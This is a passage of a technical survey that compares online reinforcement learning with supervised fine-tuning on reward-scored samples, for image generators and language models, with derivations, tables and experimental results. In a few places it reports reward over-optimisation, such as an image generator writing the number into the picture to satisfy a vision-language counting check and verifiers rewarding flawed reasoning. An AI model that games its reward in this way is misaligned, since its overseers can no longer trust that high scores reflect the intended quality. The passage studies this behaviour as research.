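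However, the samples must come from the model itself. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the same two gradients for SFT on expert demonstrations. Those demonstrations come from the start from a different distribution than the model's own answers, so the two methods generally differ even at the first step.

The gradients separate after the first update, because only online RL then samples and scores outputs from the updated policy. One can write the RL gradient as an average over the stored samples,

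$$g_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right]$$

which shows that SFT leaves out the ratio π_θ/π_ref. This ratio is 1 at first. As training makes an output more probable, the ratio gives it more influence on the next update, so early gains build on themselves.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a related result for rewards of 0 or 1, following Qin and Springenberg. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for positive u, replacing the ratio in the expected reward with 1 plus its logarithm gives a lower bound, and maximising that bound is SFT on the filtered samples. The proof assumes that the policy produces only outputs that the reference model can produce. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the reference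 model, and that Qin and Springenberg therefore put the ratio back into the SFT loss, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. This reweighting brings SFT closer to the policy gradient, but the policy still trains only on outputs in the dataset.

Besides GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the initial model's solutions and an online version of the same method. Both used the same answer check and trained only on correct solutions. They performed similarly early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later.

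### Where both methods would end up

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

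The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Under π*, the score minus the KL penalty equals β log Z for every output, and moving probability between outputs cannot improve the total.

This is the same policy that exponentially weighted SFT reaches with unlimited data and a fully flexible network.

If the network has limited capacity, the two methods can produce different policies even with unlimited data. Exponentially weighted SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when the policy misses something that π* produces often. Online RL minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the policy produces something that π* almost never does. If a prompt has two equally good styles of answer and the network can learn only one style or a blend, SFT tends towards the blend and RL towards one style. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues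 (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RL finds the policy that minimises KL(π ‖ π*) among those the network can represent. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, RL on a learned reward gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs, so sampling from the policy has no advantage in itself.

The factor exp(r/β) is never zero or infinite, so π* has the same support as the reference model. In the strict sense, then, the optimal policy has the "much different support" that Fan and colleagues describe only in RL without a KL penalty. There, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however unlikely they were before training.

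Training runs often stop far from π*. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimum of the plain objective would multiply the odds of an output by e²⁵, about 72 billion, for each extra point of reward. β alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy has moved, so developers also need to measure the KL divergence.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, which the reward model scores 1, 2 and 10. The reference model almost always produces the first and produces the third once in a thousand samples. The table compares the reference model with one round of reward-weighted SFT on unlimited data and with the RL optimum for two values of β. KL divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

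| | Reference model | Reward-weighted SFT | RL optimum, β = 1 | RL optimum, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scoring 1 | 0.900 | 0.812 | 0.097 | 0.850 |
| Output scoring 2 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.131 |
| Output scoring 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.874 | 0.019 |
| Mean score | 1.11 | 1.26 | 8.89 | 1.30 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.04 | 5.67 | 0.04 |
| True mean if the last output is worth 0 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 1.11 |

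With β = 1, RL reaches a mean score of 8.89, compared with 1.26 for SFT, but it also moves much further from the reference model (5.67 nats compared with 0.04). With β = 3, RL stays about as close to the reference model as SFT does, and its mean score is only 1.30. Nearly all of the gap at β = 1 therefore comes from optimising harder, and a reader who sees only the final scores could mistake it for an advantage of online sampling.

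If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per output, the first update raises the third output's logit by 0.009 times the learning rate under either method. Once the policy reaches the probabilities in the SFT column, the SFT gradient is zero. But at that point the policy gradient raises the third output's logit about nine times as much as it did at the start, because that output is now nine times as common.

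The lower-bound argument, which applies to any non-negative reward, leads to the same conclusion. The bound on the mean score is 1.15 for the SFT policy, fairly close to the true value of 1.26. For the RL optimum with β = 1, the bound is −1.07, although the mean score is 8.89. This RL policy has by far the highest mean score but does worse than the untrained model on the SFT objective.

Exponential weights with β = 1 would give SFT the same target of 8.89, but only if the dataset contains the third output. A dataset of 500 samples misses it 61% of the time. Training with those weights then gives a mean score of only 1.23, and no choice of weights could raise it above 2. In 20,000 samples the third output appears about twenty times, and the effective sample size is about 26. That would be enough here because the twenty copies are identical, but in a real dataset they would be twenty different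 outputs, which the network could memorise. With β = 3 the effective size is about 15,000, so a stored dataset works well only for mild optimisation.

Now suppose that the reward model overrates the third output, whose true value is 0 (last row of the table). SFT still improves slightly on the reference model, from 1.10 to 1.17, because it raises the share of the bad output only to 0.9%. The RL optimum with β = 1 falls to 0.16, although its score under the reward model is still 8.89. Experiments have measured this kind of over-optimisation in real models. At equal KL, RL does slightly worse than SFT, at 1.11, because exponential weights favour the overrated output more. However, the error has to be large to reverse the ranking. RL with β = 1 beats reward-weighted SFT as long as the third output's true value is above about 1.2.

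All the RL figures assume that the policy reaches its optimum, which requires it to sample the third output first. At the beginning, online RL is no more likely to do this than SFT. About 6% of 64-sample batches from the initial policy contain the third output. When a batch does, GRPO typically gives that output an advantage of about 7.7, compared with 0.7 for the second output, and later batches are more likely to contain it.

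If the third output does not appear early, training can make it harder to find. The earlier policy with one logit per output shows this when it is trained with a group-average baseline and no KL penalty. As long as the batches contain only the first two outputs, the updates raise the second's logit, lower the first's, and don't change the third's. By the time the policy produces the second output 99% of the time, the probability of the third has fallen from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000.

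A neural network shares parameters between outputs, so reinforcing one output can make a related one more common. In the earlier example, the prompt has twenty details, and the reference model gets each one right half the time. If the reward model gives a point for each correct detail, early updates can reinforce ordinary outputs with eleven or twelve right. Once the policy gets each detail right 70% of the time, it produces a perfect output about once in 1,250 samples, compared with once in a million at the start. If the reward model scored only perfect outputs above zero, the early updates would almost never have an output to reinforce.

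## The comparison in image generators

Fan and colleagues tested their prediction on Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. It is a diffusion model, so they first had to put image generation into a form that a policy gradient can use.

### Denoising as a series of actions

A diffusion model begins with random noise, y_T, and cleans it over T steps, often about 50, until it reaches a finished image, y_0. At each step the network takes the prompt x and the current noisy image, and predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner one. The sampler then adds a little fresh noise:

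$$y_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(y_t, t, x) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Fan and colleagues treat each step as an action. The state is the prompt plus the current noisy image, the action is the next image, and the reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores y_0. The REINFORCE gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x) \,\Big]$$

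Because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the step follows a normal distribution, and log p can be computed as −‖y_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant. The update moves the network's prediction at every step towards the noisy image that the sampler drew there if the finished image scores above the baseline, or away from it if the score is below.

### The supervised method that came first

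*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already tried reward-weighted SFT on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and eight of its nine authors went on to work on *DPOK*. The researchers generated about 27,000 images from about 2,700 simple prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and labellers marked each image good or bad. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these labels and used its predictions as the weights for fine-tuning. They also mixed in 16,000 unlabelled images from the same generator and 625,000 images from its original training data.

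Nine raters then compared images from the original and fine-tuned models on 120 prompts. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven raters thought the fine-tuned model matched the text better. Image fidelity was slightly worse after fine-tuning. At least seven raters favored the original model on fidelity in 15% of comparisons, and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Lee and colleagues saw oversaturated images that didn't look like photographs for "some specific text prompts", and occasionally duplicated objects or less variety. Fan and colleagues later wrote that supervised fine-tuning "often" degrades images in this way, a stronger claim than the original paper made.

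They attribute the damage to training on a fixed dataset from the original model. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the size and variety of the dataset matter a lot. Their FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), was 13.97 for the original model and rose to 26.59 after fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. It was 21.02 with the unlabelled images added, and 16.76 with the original training data added as well. The average reward was 0.79 in both of the last two cases, so adding the original training data improved fidelity without lowering the average reward.

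Lee and colleagues also tried the reward model without any fine-tuning. They drew 16 images per prompt from the original generator and kept the four with the highest scores. These beat randomly chosen images on alignment in 46% of comparisons, by the same seven-vote margin, with no loss of fidelity. Compared with the fine-tuned model's images, they won less often on alignment (10% to 20%) but more often on fidelity (20% to 3%). The reward model's top-ranked images looked fine, so most of the fine-tuned model's loss of fidelity probably came from the training itself. Lee and colleagues suspected that oversaturated images had ranked highly in their training set, which may still be true for some prompts. They expected online RL to do better because of its fresh samples and KL penalty, but put it off because of the tuning it would need.

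### What the DPOK experiments found

Fan and colleagues used the same generator and took their scores from ImageReward, an open reward model trained on a large set of human judgements of images. They used four prompts, for images of a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. For each prompt they trained one model with SFT and another with online RL, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

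Each method used 20,000 scored images, but the comparison did not match the amount of training on each image. The RL run drew ten images at a time and made 10,000 updates in total. The SFT run made 8,000 updates on batches of 128, or about 51 passes over its dataset.

Both methods included a KL term. For SFT, the researchers penalized the distance between the fine-tuned model's denoised image and the original model's, instead of using the related method of adding a constant γ to every reward. The two versions have the same optimum if the original model denoises its own samples perfectly and the data are unlimited. In practice, the penalty did more than the constant to prevent oversaturation.

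Both methods raised the ImageReward score on all four prompts, and RL raised it more. On a separate predictor of aesthetic quality, the SFT models scored lower than the RL models, and sometimes lower than the original generator. Human raters also preferred the RL images for both text alignment and image quality. Eight people judged each of 40 comparisons between four RL images and four SFT images.

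The researchers measured the effect of the KL terms only on the green rabbit prompt, though they also show sample images from SFT with different penalties for other prompts. Without KL, the RL model could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With KL, it scored high on both reward and aesthetics. For SFT, they tried four strengths of each kind of penalty. Stronger penalties on the denoised image gave more natural pictures but much lower ImageReward scores, and no setting matched RL on both measures. This is better evidence than a comparison at one setting, because a poorly chosen penalty can't explain SFT's weaker results, but the scores cover only one prompt.

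Two further experiments used only RL. On "Four roses", the prompt that tended to produce whiskey, fine-tuning raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12, and the model generated flowers. The researchers also trained on many prompts at once, with 50,000 images per run:

| Training prompts | ImageReward, original | ImageReward, RL | Aesthetic score, original | Aesthetic score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
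| 104 from MS-CoCo | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from Drawbench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The gains are smaller than on "Four roses", but each prompt received only a few hundred images.

### How far those results support the explanation

ImageReward was both the training reward and the evaluation metric, so the higher scores mainly show that RL was better at raising ImageReward. The human ratings are the main independent evidence, and they show that the extra reward did not make the images worse in ways people could see, at least after 20,000 images. The aesthetic predictor is also independent of the training reward, but it doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt.

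The direct comparison trains each model on one prompt, which is unusual for an image generator. Having 20,000 images for that prompt favors SFT, since a dataset of the same size spread over 200 prompts would have only 100 images for each. However, a model that makes 51 passes over images of a green rabbit may overfit in ways that a model trained on varied prompts would not. The multi-prompt experiments could have shown whether training on one prompt helps or hurts SFT overall, but they did not include SFT.

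The two methods also had different target policies, because the supervised weights were linear in the reward. The RL settings widened this difference by multiplying the reward by 10 and the KL term by 0.01, which made the KL penalty weak relative to the reward. Some of RL's lead in reward probably comes from its target favoring reward more strongly, though that wouldn't explain why its images also looked better.

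Fan and colleagues checked how well ImageReward predicted human judgements. It agreed with labellers on 86% of pairs for colour, 80% for location and composition, 74% for counting and 65% for complex prompts. But those images came from a pre-trained generator, not from the RL models. *DPOK* doesn't directly test the reward generalisation explanation, which would require repeating the comparison with better and worse reward models, or measuring the reward model's accuracy on each trained policy's images. The human ratings suggest only that ImageReward stayed accurate enough to be useful.

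### Policy gradients on exact and learned rewards

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, independently developed nearly the same online method and called it DDPO. They compared it with reward-weighted regression on three rewards. Two were based on the image's file size after JPEG compression, one favouring smaller files and the other larger ones. The third was a learned aesthetic score based on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts covered 398 animals for the file-size tasks and 45 for the aesthetic task. They trained each model on all the prompts for its task.

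The reward-weighted regression compared with DDPO was stronger than the supervised method in *DPOK*. After each round, it drew a new dataset of 10,000 images from the current model. It either weighted the images exponentially by reward or kept only the top 10% for each prompt, and the two schemes performed about equally well. DDPO still reached clearly higher rewards on all three tasks for the same number of scored images.

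File size can be measured exactly for any image, so reward generalisation can't explain DDPO's lead on those two tasks. Fresher samples might explain it, since DDPO updated its model after every 256 images. Black and colleagues tested this by changing how often the regression drew new data. Sampling more often improved the regression's results up to a point and then made them worse, and they never matched DDPO's. The decline may be partly an artefact, because the number of updates per round stayed fixed while the datasets got smaller. The model makes about five passes over a dataset of 10,000 images, and would make about 51 over one of 1,000.

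Black and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the objective. For a diffusion model, the weighted regression optimises only a bound on the image's likelihood, while DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step. A language model can compute the likelihood of its output exactly, so SFT would not have this disadvantage for text.

One experiment is also relevant to coverage. The original generator never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given RL nothing to reinforce. In a run that covered many animals and activities, the model learned from easier prompts and then improved on the harder ones. The reward measured how similar the prompt was to a vision-language model's description of the image. Black and colleagues did not run the regression on this task.

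The researchers chose not to study over-optimisation, but they give two clear examples of it. When the reward was a large file size, the model eventually produced pure high-frequency noise. When a vision-language model checked the number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. For the paper's example images, the researchers picked the last saved model before quality began to deteriorate.

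Black and colleagues also trained one model on all four *DPOK* prompts, with ImageReward and no KL penalty. After 20,000 scored images, its scores were higher than those Fan and colleagues had published, which casts some doubt on the need for a KL term in a short run. But by 25,000 images the aesthetic score on "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall, a sign of over-optimisation. The *DPOK* comparison ended at 20,000, so it gives little information about longer runs.

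### Newer generators

Many recent image generators use flow matching. The network learns a velocity, the direction in which to move a noisy image, and the sampler follows it from noise to picture. The usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise, so a policy gradient has no random actions to reinforce. To make GRPO possible, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution of images stays the same at every noise level. It used groups of 24 images, with 10 denoising steps during training to save time and 40 afterwards. The rougher training images still gave useful comparisons within a group.

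*Flow-GRPO* includes a broader comparison than *DPOK*. The SFT baseline trained on the best image in each group. The other baselines were reward-weighted regression and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of images, here the best and worst in each group. Each baseline had an offline version, which sampled images from the original model throughout, and an online version, which switched to the current model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat them all by a wide margin on a learned human-preference reward and on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects, colours and positions.

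So the ordering from 2023 held on a newer generator, with two kinds of reward and many prompts. The evidence is limited to training curves, without human ratings, and the paper describes a hyperparameter search for online DPO but not for the supervised baselines. SFT improved over training, but reward-weighted regression did not. Online DPO, which also learns from low-scoring images, came second. Online SFT had fairly fresh samples and still lost, so fresh samples alone don't seem to be enough.

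Liu and colleagues also repeated the KL ablation on three tasks. The image-quality column below gives the DeQA score, an automatic rating of distortion and damaged detail. The original model scored 4.07.

| Task | Score before | Score without KL | Score with KL | Image quality without KL | Image quality with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and positions (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
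| Writing text in images | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

Without the KL penalty, Flow-GRPO's image quality fell on the first two tasks, where the reward doesn't measure it. On the preference task, quality didn't fall, but the model produced nearly identical pictures from different random seeds. These results support Fan and colleagues' finding from the green rabbit. They also go against a suggestion, which Black and colleagues cite, that a KL penalty may be equivalent to stopping early, because with the penalty Flow-GRPO took longer to train but reached about the same reward with better images.

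### A supervised loss on fresh samples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, returned to the supervised loss but applied it to online samples and used the bad images too. Their method first converts each image's score into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image in its group. It then adds noise to the image and minimises

$$r\,\|v_{\text{old}} + \kappa d - v\|^2 \;+\; (1-r)\,\|v_{\text{old}} - \kappa d - v\|^2, \qquad d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$$

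Here v is the correct velocity for that noised image, v_old is the prediction of the model that generated the image, v_θ is the new model's prediction, and κ is a constant (the paper calls it β). The loss moves the new model towards v for the best images, where r = 1, and away from v for the worst, where r = 0. For an average image, it only pulls the new model back towards v_old. Since the loss is a sum of squares, it can't fall below zero, whereas a log-likelihood loss with negative weights can fall without limit.

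With unlimited data, the best prediction is

$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\Delta$$

where Δ points from the old model towards one trained only on the good images. The good images alone would therefore be enough to find the direction, and κ sets how far to go. With real, finite samples the bad images seem to matter a great deal. Zheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only on the good ones led to collapse.

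DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO on four tasks. On GenEval it went from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. (The low starting score comes from switching off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.)

This result complicates Black and colleagues' explanation. DiffusionNFT never computes the probability of a denoising step, yet it outperforms a method that does. A supervised loss can evidently work very well for image generators if the samples are generated during training and the loss pushes the model away from low-scoring ones. Online training still beats training on a fixed scored dataset, as it did in 2023, but policy gradients no longer beat supervised losses in general.

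Work in 2026 has continued to build on the online methods. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains flow-matching models on samples from earlier policies and uses probability ratios to correct for the difference between those policies and the current one. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to image.

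## When the reward is exact

Replacing the learned reward model with a verifier removes both scoring errors and the reward generalisation that Fan and colleagues expected to favour online RL. If online RL still performs better, the cause must be how the two methods use the scores, such as which samples they train on, what they do with failures and how much weight they give each prompt.

With unlimited samples and no KL penalty, both methods could in principle reach 100% accuracy on the training problems. Any difference between them must come from limited samples and training, or from how well the models do on new problems.

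### What the check leaves out

A verifier for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning gets full reward if its answer is right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked at problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time and read the solutions that reached the right answer. The untrained model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On competition problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Since one valid solution was enough for a problem to count, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning could be higher than the share of problems without a valid solution.

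Training can reinforce such reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the result of RL depends on the base model. If the base model is poor, choosing the right intermediate step may not clearly improve the chance of a correct final answer, and RL can then settle on flawed reasoning that sometimes works. SFT on correct answers doesn't prevent this either, because it accepts the same solutions.

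The program also has to find the answer in the text. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) first used a checker that required a particular answer line. It marked 3,326 correct answers wrong in a run of 49,600, and about a quarter of the problems it labelled hard had correct answers in a format it rejected. Chaudhry fixed the checker before training, because otherwise both methods would have trained the model partly on formatting.

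### The same prompts and the same verifier

Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on generated counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter language model. One of the harder problems is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

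To measure difficulty, Chaudhry drew eight answers to each problem from the untrained model. Problems with six or more correct answers counted as easy, those with two to five as medium, and the rest as hard. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model got right at least once but not every time.

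For SFT, the untrained model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry trained it on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO took 300 steps, each with eight answers to each of eight problems. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods therefore had 19,200 scored answers. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for SFT on each set, 27 in all, and kept the best on validation problems. GRPO had a single recipe, adapted from earlier work by Bauer and colleagues, with no search. A badly tuned SFT baseline is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, which are averages over three training runs on 300 new problems:

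| Training problems | SFT accuracy | GRPO accuracy | GRPO's lead in points | GRPO on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 40.7% |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 58.0% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 52.7% |

The untrained model scored 67.3% overall and 29.0% on hard problems. The SFT models made no progress on hard problems, scoring between 23.3% and 29.7%. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems (85% of it after training on the mixed set). Every model, including the untrained one, scored at least 92% on easy problems.

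How each method weights its samples may explain part of this. SFT kept every correct answer, so hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples from the mixed set (7%), although they made up a third of the prompts. GRPO gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. Chaudhry acknowledges that a cap on examples per problem might have narrowed the gap.

Two control runs replaced the correctness reward in GRPO. One used random rewards, and accuracy fell to 47.7%. A random reward has an expected gradient of zero, so gradient noise over 300 steps probably caused the drop. The other rewarded any complete answer in the right format, correct or not, and reached 63.7%. Neither control beat the untrained model on this measure, which suggests that GRPO needed the correctness reward, although each control was a single run.

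Formatting matters more when the model samples its answers at random than when it always chooses the most likely next token. SFT raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the format reward raised it to 60.3%. On GSM8K, a separate set of grade-school problems, the format reward reached 93.2%, about the same as GRPO's 92.7% to 93.3%. A developer who saw only the GSM8K results could mistake an improvement in formatting for one in mathematical ability.

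Chaudhry also gave SFT fresher samples by training on the curated problems in three rounds, with the model writing new answers before the second and third. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Some of that may come from extra training, since this version made 18% more updates. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO learning from wrong answers, sampling in 300 rounds instead of three, using a learning rate five times as high, or drawing more samples on this set, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

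The main limitation is that one-round SFT did not clearly improve on the untrained model. GRPO's lead over SFT is thus about as large as its gain over the untrained model, and the experiment shows only that GRPO beat this particular SFT recipe. The experiment also covers one task and one model, and trains only a small set of added weights. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points, not much less than the 3.2 points from resampling.

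The comparison is also complicated by a limit of 4,352 tokens for both methods, since an answer that reached it scored zero. GRPO's models wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often. Even if every cut-off SFT answer counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a harder set with larger ranges and more steps, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

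GRPO did not always take more compute than SFT. On the mixed set, GRPO took 27 GPU-hours and training the chosen SFT model took 7, but the eight other SFT settings took another 22, bringing the SFT total to 29.

### Solving more problems or solving them more often

A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts. *Pass@k* is the average of this chance over a set of problems. On the first 100 of Chaudhry's test problems, the untrained model had a pass@64 of 98.0%, the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, and the SFT models 94.0% to 96.3%. So GRPO mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. But this test could hardly have shown anything else, because the untrained model had failed on only two problems.

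Yue and colleagues tested this on harder problems, comparing models before and after RL with verifiers on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

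An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose the base model solves each problem 10% of the time, and the trained model always solves one and never the other. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in per-problem accuracy, where RL increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

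Correct solutions can lose probability without ever appearing in a batch, as the rare output did in the earlier example with three outputs. *BroRL* (2025) shows that this effect weakens as the number of samples per prompt grows, and in its simulation large groups eliminated the losses. Yue and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a real model, where raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty in their experiments left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because a KL penalty kept outputs more varied in *Flow-GRPO*'s image experiments.

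By contrast, SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, produced a model that beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. However, this is training on a teacher's outputs rather than scored-data SFT.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that RL doesn't teach a model to solve new problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise it, but can make the model's solutions less varied and make it less successful on other problems. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve some new problems.

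Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th pass over the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

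The counts of newly solvable problems are weak evidence on their own. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the "new" problems may be ones it could already solve, but rarely. The rise in total pass@256 is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on singling out problems with a noisy test.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves skills the model already has, which lets it solve long problems it couldn't solve before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The result of a pass@64 test would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success, even though the model could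 already do every step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that RL changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Other work from 2026 aims to widen the range of problems a model can solve, or at least to keep it from losing the ones it already can. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage comes from not losing those problems, and according to the paper, going further still requires something else, such as a teacher's solutions, search or a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which a model typically moves from easier problems to harder ones. Easier prompts also helped Black and colleagues' image generator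 with harder ones.

These results don't settle what much larger RL runs can do. Chaudhry's whole project took 253 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek R1's RL training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling up would let RL overtake the base model. Either way, better reliability is valuable for a product that gives one answer per request. A fall in pass@k matters more to a developer who can draw hundreds of answers and check each one.

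### Why exact scores can still teach slowly

A reward that is exact, or that ranks outputs perfectly, can still be a poor training signal if it gives all of the policy's outputs nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties of a reward model. *Accuracy* is the share of output pairs the model ranks correctly. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own outputs are.

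The reason variance matters is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable logit per output. With V for the mean score on a prompt, the policy gradient for output y and the squared length of the whole gradient are

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big), \qquad \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. In the green rabbit example, a reward model that scores green rabbits 0.501 and brown ones 0.500 ranks them just as accurately as one that scores them 1.5 and 0.5. But its gradient is a thousand times smaller, because moving probability between outputs with almost equal scores barely changes the mean score.

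For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient.

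They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one gives a single good output a much higher score than everything else and ranks the rest badly, which is enough for fast initial progress. By a similar argument, the best reward model depends on the policy, since outputs common for one policy may be very rare for another.

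The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on seven rewards, all normalised to the same scale. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on its judgements, using different shares of pairs from the policy itself, and made a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but brought the scores closer together. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

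| Reward | Variance on the policy's outputs | Pairs of the policy's outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned from other models' pairs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

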